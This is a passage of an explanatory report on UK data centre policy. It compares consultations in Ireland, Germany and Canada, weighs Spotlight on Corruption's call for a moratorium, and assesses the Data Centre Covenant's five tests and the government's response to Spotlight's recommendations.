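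The final policy was also less strict than what came before. The lawyers O'Neill and Loughrey write in *Re-balancing the digital bargain* that it replaced a "moratorium style approach" with conditions under which large data centres could connect again. The CRU expects high demand for connections, and early feedback from grid operators suggests that the industry could need another 5.8 GW in the medium term.

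Some of the new generation will probably burn gas, because the CRU requires large data centres to have power or storage available on demand, which wind and solar farms cannot guarantee. Alexander (2026) reports in *Completely lacking in teeth* that Ireland's earlier restrictions also pushed some developers towards gas, at "islanded" sites that run on turbines without a grid connection. Government policy is against such sites. Paul Murphy, an opposition member of the Irish parliament, told Alexander that data centres had taken up all the renewable capacity Ireland had added since 2017. If he is right, even a quota of new renewable power may do little more than stop the problem from getting worse.

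### Canada

Canada held two national consultations that Spotlight could be referring to, and neither was specifically about data centres. The federal industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), held the earlier one from 26 June to 6 September 2024. It was about how to spend C$2 billion on access to computing power for AI.

ISED's *What We Heard Report* (2024) counts more than 1,000 submissions, including 942 responses to an online survey. Industry provided 49% of the survey responses, researchers and universities 20%, and government and non-profit bodies 12%. Another 13%, or about 120, came from people who described themselves as interested Canadians. The ministry also approached 19 Indigenous organisations, 11 of which took part.

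The survey's 13 questions covered topics such as the cost of computing, the benefits of Canadian ownership and how to keep AI researchers in the country, but none were about emissions, water or electricity use. Respondents still raised the environment often enough for the ministry to call it a recurring theme, and they asked for more efficient data centres in places with clean electricity.

The second consultation ran through October 2025 and drew more than 11,000 people, by far the largest known response in any of the three countries. It covered AI strategy as a whole, including jobs, education, public trust and security. Infrastructure was one of eight themes in ISED's summary of the replies, *Engagements on Canada’s next AI strategy*. Respondents wanted "sovereign, sustainable" infrastructure, but the consultation was not designed to find out what limits they would put on data centres.

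Canada's consultation drew a large response but was still controversial. Civil society groups complained that the government's AI task force lacked human rights experts and others, and that the survey steered people towards particular answers. The law professor Teresa Scassa writes in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that these groups boycotted the consultation and set up their own. *Canada's AI strategy falls short on protecting communities*, by the environmental group Stand.earth, cites a press report that Evan Solomon, the AI minister, met energy and mining companies but no environmental groups while developing the strategy. Canada is therefore an odd choice as a model, since Spotlight found the same gap in British ministers' meetings.

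The resulting strategy, ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, came out in June 2026. Its pages on data centres promise to link new development with "robust environmental standards", a phrase very close to Spotlight's own, but set no limits on water use or emissions. The government had also asked companies to propose AI data centres of more than 100 MW. ISED's *Enabling large-scale sovereign AI data centres* lists low environmental impact, Indigenous participation and the use of Canadian suppliers as grounds for preferring a proposal.

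In September 2026 Solomon announced five principles for data centres, one of which is to minimise water use and environmental harm. Twenty-three companies signed, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The principles contain no binding definitions or penalties, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and others sign Canada’s new data centre framework*. Solomon argued that local authorities could use them to hold companies to account and that provinces could write rules with "more legislative teeth". In CTV News' *Why federal guidelines for AI data centres are facing pushback*, Dru Jay of the Council of Canadians, a campaign group, said that a company breaking its commitments would face "no consequences at all from the federal government".

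Provinces have more direct control over electricity and planning, and Ontario did consult specifically on data centres. It gave people 30 days from 13 August 2026 to comment on how the province should judge a project's economic and strategic value (Ontario Ministry of Energy and Mines, *Economic and Strategic Assessment Framework for New Data Centres*, 2026). The law firm McCarthy Tétrault says the answers could affect which data centres get access to the grid (*Ontario launches data centre playbook*, 2026). In Alberta, some large projects have avoided full environmental assessments, according to a statement published by the campaign group Environmental Defence (*Statement from Stephen Legault*). The claim that consultation gave Canada stronger environmental requirements is therefore wrong at the national level, unless a voluntary principle counts as a requirement.

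### How the UK compares

The UK has held a consultation much like Ireland's. Ofgem, the energy regulator, set out plans to manage the queue for grid connections in *Proposed data centre connection reforms* (2026) and took replies from 29 July to 16 September. Developers would pay a commitment fee and have to meet milestones to keep their place. *Connecting data centres to the power grid*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, lists several related exercises since November 2025, including a consultation by the energy department in March 2026.

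If Ireland's consultation on grid connections counts as consultation on a national data centre strategy, Ofgem's should too. However, Ofgem's main proposals are meant to deter speculative projects, while the Irish policy also requires new renewable power.

| Consultation | Dates | Responses | Environmental result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, data centre strategy | 21 August to about 25 September 2025 | Unclear | Plans to ease existing efficiency rules; support for EU standards |
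| Ireland, grid connections, second round | February to 4 April 2025 | Unclear | 80% from new renewables |
| Canada, computing for AI | 26 June to 6 September 2024 | More than 1,000 | No binding national rule |
| Canada, AI strategy | 1 to 31 October 2025 | More than 11,000 | A promise of standards, then voluntary principles |
| UK, grid connections | 29 July to 16 September 2026 | Unclear | None among the main proposals |
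| UK, draft National Policy Statement | 28 October 2026 to 8 January 2027 | Still open | Not yet decided |

The consultation on the draft National Policy Statement compares fairly well. At 72 days, it is about twice as long as Germany's and as long as Canada's in 2024. The statement will also have more legal force than the German strategy or the Canadian principles, because ministers will normally have to follow it when they decide applications. Cullen International's *Countries around the world take different approaches to data centre development* (2026), a survey of national rules published in August, lists Germany and Ireland among the countries with rules on data centres' energy supply and the UK among those that have proposed them. Canada is on neither list.

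Germany did better than the UK on timing, so Spotlight's comparison is fair on that point. The German government asked open questions roughly seven months before it adopted a strategy, when respondents could still suggest what the strategy should cover. The UK had named all five AI Growth Zones before it published the draft policy statement, and it has never asked the public about a national strategy.

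But none of the three countries used its consultation to ask whether it should have more data centres. Germany's coalition agreement had already made expansion a goal, Canada had already budgeted the money, and the Irish regulator was looking for a way to let data centres connect again. In a similar consultation, the British government would probably have taken growth for granted too.

Wider consultation in the UK might not have produced stricter rules. If most of the replies had come from developers, ministers could have come under more pressure to relax environmental requirements, as in Germany. Ireland had a more urgent reason to act, because data centres were using about a fifth of its electricity when it wrote its policy, compared with 2.5% in the UK now.

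## Should new data centres be paused, and what has the government offered instead?

In September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham declined to back a pause on new data centres. Spotlight on Corruption called for one on 27 October. The next day, the government published the Data Centre Covenant, which offers quicker grid connections to "strategic" data centres that meet five tests. By early December, the government had not fully met any of Spotlight's recommendations and had clearly moved towards only one, on environmental standards.

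### What Spotlight recommends

Spotlight on Corruption sorts its recommendations to the government into three groups:

- on access, publish plans for engaging with interested groups, meet community and environmental groups alongside industry, and try new ways of involving the public in AI policy;
- on transparency, publish environmental and social impact assessments for the zones, and detailed monthly data on meetings with AI companies;
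- on accountability, halt new data centres until stringent regulations exist, make data centres meet high environmental standards and report their emissions, electricity and water use, and make the financial sector report each year on the effects of its use of AI.

Publishing data on ministers' meetings every month would take some staff time, while a moratorium could delay billions of pounds of investment. Someone could accept everything Spotlight found about those meetings and still oppose a moratorium, because those findings concern how the government made its policy, not how much harm data centres do.

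Spotlight's headline call is for a pause on new AI Growth Zones and AI data centres, but its detailed recommendation covers all "new data centres", which would include an ordinary one for a bank or a hospital group. It is also unclear whether the pause would apply to sites that already have planning permission, such as the ten data centres in the North East.

Ministers in London could stop naming zones at any time. Stopping planning approvals across the UK would be harder, because the Scottish and Welsh governments, which control planning in three of the five zones, would normally have to agree.

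### The case for a pause

The Green Party called in August for a pause on approving new data centres because of their water and energy use. Barber reports that the party's deputy leader, Rachel Millward, repeated the call after *Zoned Out* came out and wanted to "slam the brakes" before new data centres drained water supplies and wrecked the UK's carbon budget. Millward also cited a freedom of information response as proof that the government does not know what existing data centres are used for. If that is right, ministers will struggle to work out how much capacity already serves AI and how much more the country needs.

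Ian Lavery, the MP for Blyth and Ashington, wanted a pause until regulation catches up and asked for a Critical National Infrastructure Levy, according to Stan.

Action to Protect Rural Scotland coordinates local campaigns against data centres. Alexander reports that developers have planned or announced at least 6 GW of data centres in Scotland, which is as much as the government thinks the whole UK will need by 2030. NESO, the electricity system operator, has suggested that up to 20% of future data centre demand could go to Scotland. In its scenarios, 4 to 6 GW is connected across Great Britain by 2030, so Scotland's share would be around 1 GW. NESO says the 20% is not a forecast or a target. Developers will probably drop many of the projects, but residents have to respond to each application without knowing which are serious.

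The best argument for pausing new data centres before writing the rules is that planning permission is hard to take back. A council that revokes it normally has to pay compensation, and a data centre may run for decades. Strict rules introduced in 2028 could therefore miss many sites approved in 2026 and 2027.

New York's governor has tried a limited version, pausing state environmental permits for up to a year for data centres that use at least 50 MW. The think tank Brookings is sceptical of such measures and argues in *data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* that a moratorium works only if officials use the time to gather data, become more transparent and get legislators, companies and residents working together. Spotlight's other recommendations would have officials do roughly that kind of work during a pause. But Spotlight's proposed pause, unlike New York's, has no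 end date, so its length would depend on how quickly, if at all, ministers write the rules.

### The case against a pause

Stan reports that Lavery asked Burnham in the Commons on 9 September 2026 whether new data centres should be paused. Burnham replied, "At this point, I won't go as far as a moratorium." Burnham wanted communities to see the benefits of data centres in their areas, and pointed to the AI Growth Zones. The words "at this point" allow for a later change of position, but nothing the government has done since suggests one.

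The government set out its fuller case in HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026). It estimates that the UK will need 6 GW of AI data centre capacity by 2030 to protect the national interest. It argues that, as the NHS and defence come to depend on AI, the country "cannot rely entirely on infrastructure located overseas", and that capacity at home would give it more options if computing power ran short worldwide. It also says developers already face a "robust regulatory framework" on water, noise, air quality and pollution. On that view, most of the strict rules Spotlight wants to wait for already exist.

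Sources differ on what the 6 GW figure covers. Clark and colleagues give it as the need for data centres of all kinds, in which case the UK's existing 2 GW counts towards it and another 4 GW would be enough. The Treasury gives it as the need for AI data centres alone, which may mean companies have to build nearly all of it. The Treasury gives no calculation for the estimate.

Either reading leaves little time. A one-year pause would use up almost a quarter of the 50 months between the Covenant and the end of 2030. It would cause more delay if it covered sites that already have permission. But it might not interrupt much building, because only 13% of planned capacity is under construction, according to Science Works research reported in Koopman (2026), *Healey’s grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls*. More than two-fifths of planned capacity has no announced tenant, and Will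 Stone, who contributed to the research, concluded that demand for computing in the UK "might be low too". Some developers may have unannounced tenants, but the finding gives ministers a reason to check their estimate of need before hurrying to meet it.

The argument about foreign infrastructure is sound about location, since a data centre in Northumberland is subject to British law and a foreign government can't easily switch it off. But QTS at Blyth and CoreWeave in Lanarkshire are both American companies, so building at home reduces dependence on overseas sites much more than on overseas companies.

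Companies can also invest elsewhere. Clark and colleagues report that the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, found that powering a data centre costs four times as much in the UK as in the United States, and more than in other European markets. Microsoft recently withdrew from a large AI data centre planned with Nscale in Essex, after delays in getting power threatened the timetable. This shows that a large investor will not wait indefinitely, and a moratorium would add another delay. It might also worry investors after it ended. But the problem in Essex was the grid, so ending the debate about a pause would not have solved it.

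The Sovereign AI Leadership (SAIL) taskforce, whose members include Nvidia, Microsoft and Cisco, thinks ministers have about a year to build public support before opposition spreads in Britain. It points to American cases where organised residents stopped projects that already had permits, according to EconoTimes' *UK AI Taskforce Seeks Business-Rate Incentives for Data Center Hosts* (2026). SAIL proposes offering more to the areas that host data centres rather than building less.

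### The Covenant's five tests

The chancellor, John Healey, announced the Covenant alongside the Budget. The government described it as an offer of "faster and more certain delivery" in return for "responsible development" (quoted in Woollacott, 2026, *Data Centre Covenant*). The Covenant encourages all data centres to meet the tests, but requires this only of "strategic" ones that want the extra help.

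Under the electricity test, data centres should cover any energy costs they create, so that households and other businesses do not pay them. Operators should also make "credible commitments" for the grid capacity they request, a condition aimed at speculative projects that hold up the grid connection queue. A data centre in Lanarkshire could receive the planned electricity discount and still meet this test, provided the discount is no larger than what the grid saves by having it there, because other customers would pay for any excess.

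Under the next test, which covers communities, the developer of a strategic data centre should agree a Local Benefit Plan committing it to "substantial investment" in local priorities such as transport, parks and town centres. HM Treasury wants developers to write the plan with the local community and link it to the size of the development. This investment would be on top of what planning law already requires developers to pay towards local infrastructure. The Treasury has not set a minimum sum, so the amount could differ widely between places such as Blyth and Bridgend.

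A Local Benefit Plan gives residents a say in how a developer's money is spent, but not in whether the data centre should be there. It may not help the developer get planning permission from a council. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that a council could not count a wind turbine developer's promised community fund in the project's favour, because the payments had nothing to do with the use of the land. The same objection could apply to a data centre developer's money for a park on the other side of town.

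The environmental test is the only one of the five with a numerical standard. It says new data centres should have a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.3 or better, which means the rest of the site can use up to 30% as much electricity as the computers. That is better than the German average of 1.43, but close to what developers already plan. The developer at East Havering assumed 1.326, and cutting that to 1.3 would save about 2% of the site's electricity. The target does not limit how much electricity the computers use, so a data centre could double its total use and still meet it.

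The test also covers water and heat. Data centres should minimise their demand on public water supplies, for example with closed-loop cooling, and reuse waste heat where there is a viable local user. Sealed cooling often takes more electricity, so meeting the water target can make the PUE target harder to meet. Strategic data centres should report every year on energy, water, emissions, efficiency, heat reuse and "flexibility services", such as cutting demand when the grid is short of power. The government will "strongly encourage" existing operators to do the same. It sets no limit on emissions or water use, and no minimum share of renewable electricity like the ones in Ireland and Germany.

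The Treasury wants developers to create well-paid jobs that last beyond construction, pay for apprenticeships and favour British suppliers. It gives no number of jobs per site, which avoids another disputed forecast. The most strategically important sites should also make a "meaningful contribution" to British AI hardware, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026). That could help British chip designers such as Fractile if large operators bought from them.

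Under the security test, data centres should provide reliable computing for the NHS and other public services, share relevant information with the government, work with the National Cyber Security Centre and take part in exercises on which essential services to prioritise. This test relates most directly to the government's case against relying on other countries, because a data centre in Britain is of limited use in a crisis if all its capacity is committed to customers abroad.

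### What strategic data centres get

A new Ministerial Control Centre will coordinate the extra help. The AI minister will chair it, with support from the Exchequer Secretary to the Treasury and ministers from the energy department. Bot Mutiny's account names nobody from the environment department, which is responsible for water policy. For sites with enough "strategic value", the government plans to:

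- reserve and reallocate grid connections, including capacity that other projects give up;
- work with NESO and the network companies to find places with spare capacity before 2030;
- help transfer existing connection contracts dated before 2030 to strategically important data centres;
- allow temporary power generation on site until the grid connection is ready.

The first three measures move a developer up the queue for a grid connection. They are worth much less to a developer that already has one, so the Covenant gives the weakest incentive to the projects likely to open soonest.

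The government has not yet defined "strategic" and promises details and additional criteria "in due course", so a developer in one of the five zones can't be sure of qualifying. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *UK Data Centre Covenant May Cloud Investment Decisions* warn that the uncertainty could complicate investment decisions. Koopman reports that Peter Griffiths, who chairs the developer Argyll Data Development, welcomed the Covenant but said that what mattered was how quickly the government turned proposals into "working infrastructure".

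Enforcement is also weak. Bot Mutiny found no penalty in the Covenant for failing a test. The government can withhold its help from a developer that refuses to sign up, but a data centre gets its grid connection at the start, years before the jobs, annual reports and heat reuse are due. Once connected, the operator would face little consequence for breaking a promise unless the government had made it part of a contract or a planning condition. The details the government has promised could still include such terms.

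### Gas turbines and the campaigners' response

Kat Jones of Action to Protect Rural Scotland told Alexander that the Covenant was "completely lacking in teeth" and would "throw our climate commitments under the bus". Jones contrasted it with policy in Denmark, which is moving data centres to the back of the queue for the grid. The UK is moving data centres it considers strategic up the queue.

Much of the worry is about fossil fuels, which BusinessGreen's *British Datacentre Covenant* (2026) also identifies as the main fear. On-site generation can mean gas turbines. The government plans to allow it only for "exceptionally strategic" projects, only when it cannot find capacity in time through its other measures, and under a "tightly controlled framework". A spokesperson told Alexander that the government expects data centres to use clean British power, with exceptions "only in extremely limited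 circumstances".

If that holds, the effect on emissions would be small in total but large for each site. A 100 MW data centre running at full power uses 876 GWh a year. On gas, at 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, it would emit about 350,000 tonnes a year, compared with about 120,000 tonnes at the grid rate assumed for East Havering. Each year of waiting for the grid would therefore add some 230,000 tonnes. There is no published limit on how long "temporary" gas power can last, and grid connections are often late.

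The exceptions may not stay rare. Projects near Slough and Cardiff and in Buckinghamshire and Bedfordshire are considering on-site gas turbines, according to a BBC report that Alexander cites. They were doing so whether or not the government called them strategic. The Covenant is voluntary, so it is unclear whether the new framework would restrict developers who do not ask for the government's help.

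### Business rates

Councils in England's two zones will also keep all the growth in business rates for 25 years. On DSIT's estimate, that would come to £125 million to £250 million per completed site, before inflation. The true figure would be lower, because a site that takes five years to build would pay the full amount for only 20 of those years.

SAIL wants councils outside the zones to keep more of the tax from data centres too. Donald Campbell of Foxglove objects that under this plan the companies "would not pay a penny more". The money would come out of what central government now receives, and Campbell warned that services such as the NHS could bear the cost. EconoTimes reports that SAIL had not worked out how much central government would lose. The objection also applies to the existing arrangement in the zones, which changes who receives the tax but not how much data centres pay.

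A Local Benefit Plan is different because the developer pays for it. SAIL had proposed a similar framework, with community benefits tied to the size of each project, and the Guardian reported the proposal six days before the Covenant came out. The government had probably written most of the Covenant by then. SAIL could have suggested the framework privately beforehand, but charging bigger projects more is not unusual, and ministers could have thought of it on their own.

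The zones' tax break may soon be less unusual. By the end of the decade, local and regional authorities will together keep all the business rates raised in their areas, according to *Budget 2026* (Notes on Local Government, 2026). Councils will get at least 70% and mayoral authorities 20%, and the government has yet to allocate the rest. An English council outside the zones would then also have a financial reason to welcome a data centre. It is not yet clear how the new system will affect the 25-year promise to the zones.

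### Parliament's committee

Parliament is examining the draft National Policy Statement while the public consultation is still open. The Commons has set up a committee for this, chaired by Toby Perkins and made up of MPs from seven select committees. According to UK Parliament, the committee launched a call for evidence on 4 December and will accept submissions until 21 December. People have 17 days to submit evidence, compared with 72 days to respond to the government's consultation. The committee attributes this to a short timetable.

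The committee has to decide whether the draft is a suitable framework for judging applications, then recommend changes. Several of its questions cover issues that an inspector looking at one site cannot resolve, including whether the draft deals properly with the combined effect of many data centres on energy infrastructure, and of several in one area on the environment. The committee also asks about water stress, the Green Belt, the 100 MW threshold and how much weight decision-makers should give to local benefits.

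One of the inquiry's questions is how effective the government's consultation on the draft is. Spotlight or a local campaign could use it to give MPs evidence about exclusion, although the inquiry does not cover the zones themselves. Under the Planning Act, ministers must respond to the committee's recommendations but do not have to accept them.

The first hearing is on 7 December, according to UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of the draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026). Witnesses from techUK, the Social Market Foundation and the Crown Hosting Framework Authority will discuss the national need for data centres and public confidence in planning. National Grid, NESO and Ofgem will then answer questions on electricity, including whether growth in data centres is compatible with the government's 2030 clean power goal. None of the six witnesses represents an environmental or community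 group, which is understandable for a session on need and energy. The committee plans more hearings, so it is too early to judge how balanced the inquiry will be.

### Has the government met the recommendations?

Spotlight published its recommendations less than six weeks ago, so in several cases "not met" may only mean "not yet".

| Recommendation | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish stakeholder engagement plans | Not met |
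| Meet public-interest groups alongside industry | No evidence yet |
| Adopt new forms of public participation | Not met |
| Publish impact assessments for the strategy and each zone | Not met |
| Publish monthly data on meetings with AI companies | Not met |
| Pause new zones and data centres | Refused for data centres; no new zones since January |
| Require high environmental standards and reporting | Partly met |
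| Require annual reports on AI from the financial sector | Not met |

A published engagement plan would set out whom ministers intend to consult on AI policy, and when. The business department's consultation on the draft National Policy Statement is no substitute, because it covers only that document.

It will be hard to tell whether ministers have started meeting such groups until departments publish their returns for the last three months of 2026, probably in spring 2027. The government has said it welcomes these groups' views, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK AI Datacentre Policy* (2026), but the Covenant does not commit ministers to any meetings.

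New forms of participation could include a citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen residents hear evidence and make recommendations. The government has instead used an ordinary written consultation. The Treasury wants communities to have a "meaningful say" in Local Benefit Plans, so a developer could use an assembly to draw one up, but the assembly could discuss only how to spend the money.

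The government has released no impact assessment of the zones. The annual reports required of strategic data centres would not replace one, because operators would write them after the buildings had opened. Ministers had still not responded by late November to the Ethics and Integrity Commission's proposal for monthly returns of meeting data.

Burnham has rejected a moratorium on data centres. The government has not announced a pause on new zones and could still name a sixth, although the lack of new zones since Lanarkshire in January 2026 looks a little like the pause Spotlight wants.

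The government has come closest to meeting Spotlight's request for environmental standards. It expects strategic data centres to report on emissions, electricity and water, the three subjects Spotlight listed. However, Spotlight asked for a requirement on data centres in general, while the government has made reporting a condition of help for strategic data centres, a group it has yet to define. The Covenant came out only a day after *Zoned Out*, so Spotlight can't take credit for the progress.

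The financial sector recommendation has little to do with where data centres are built or who met ministers about them. None of the Covenant's tests applies to banks or insurers, and a reporting rule for them would more naturally come from financial regulators.
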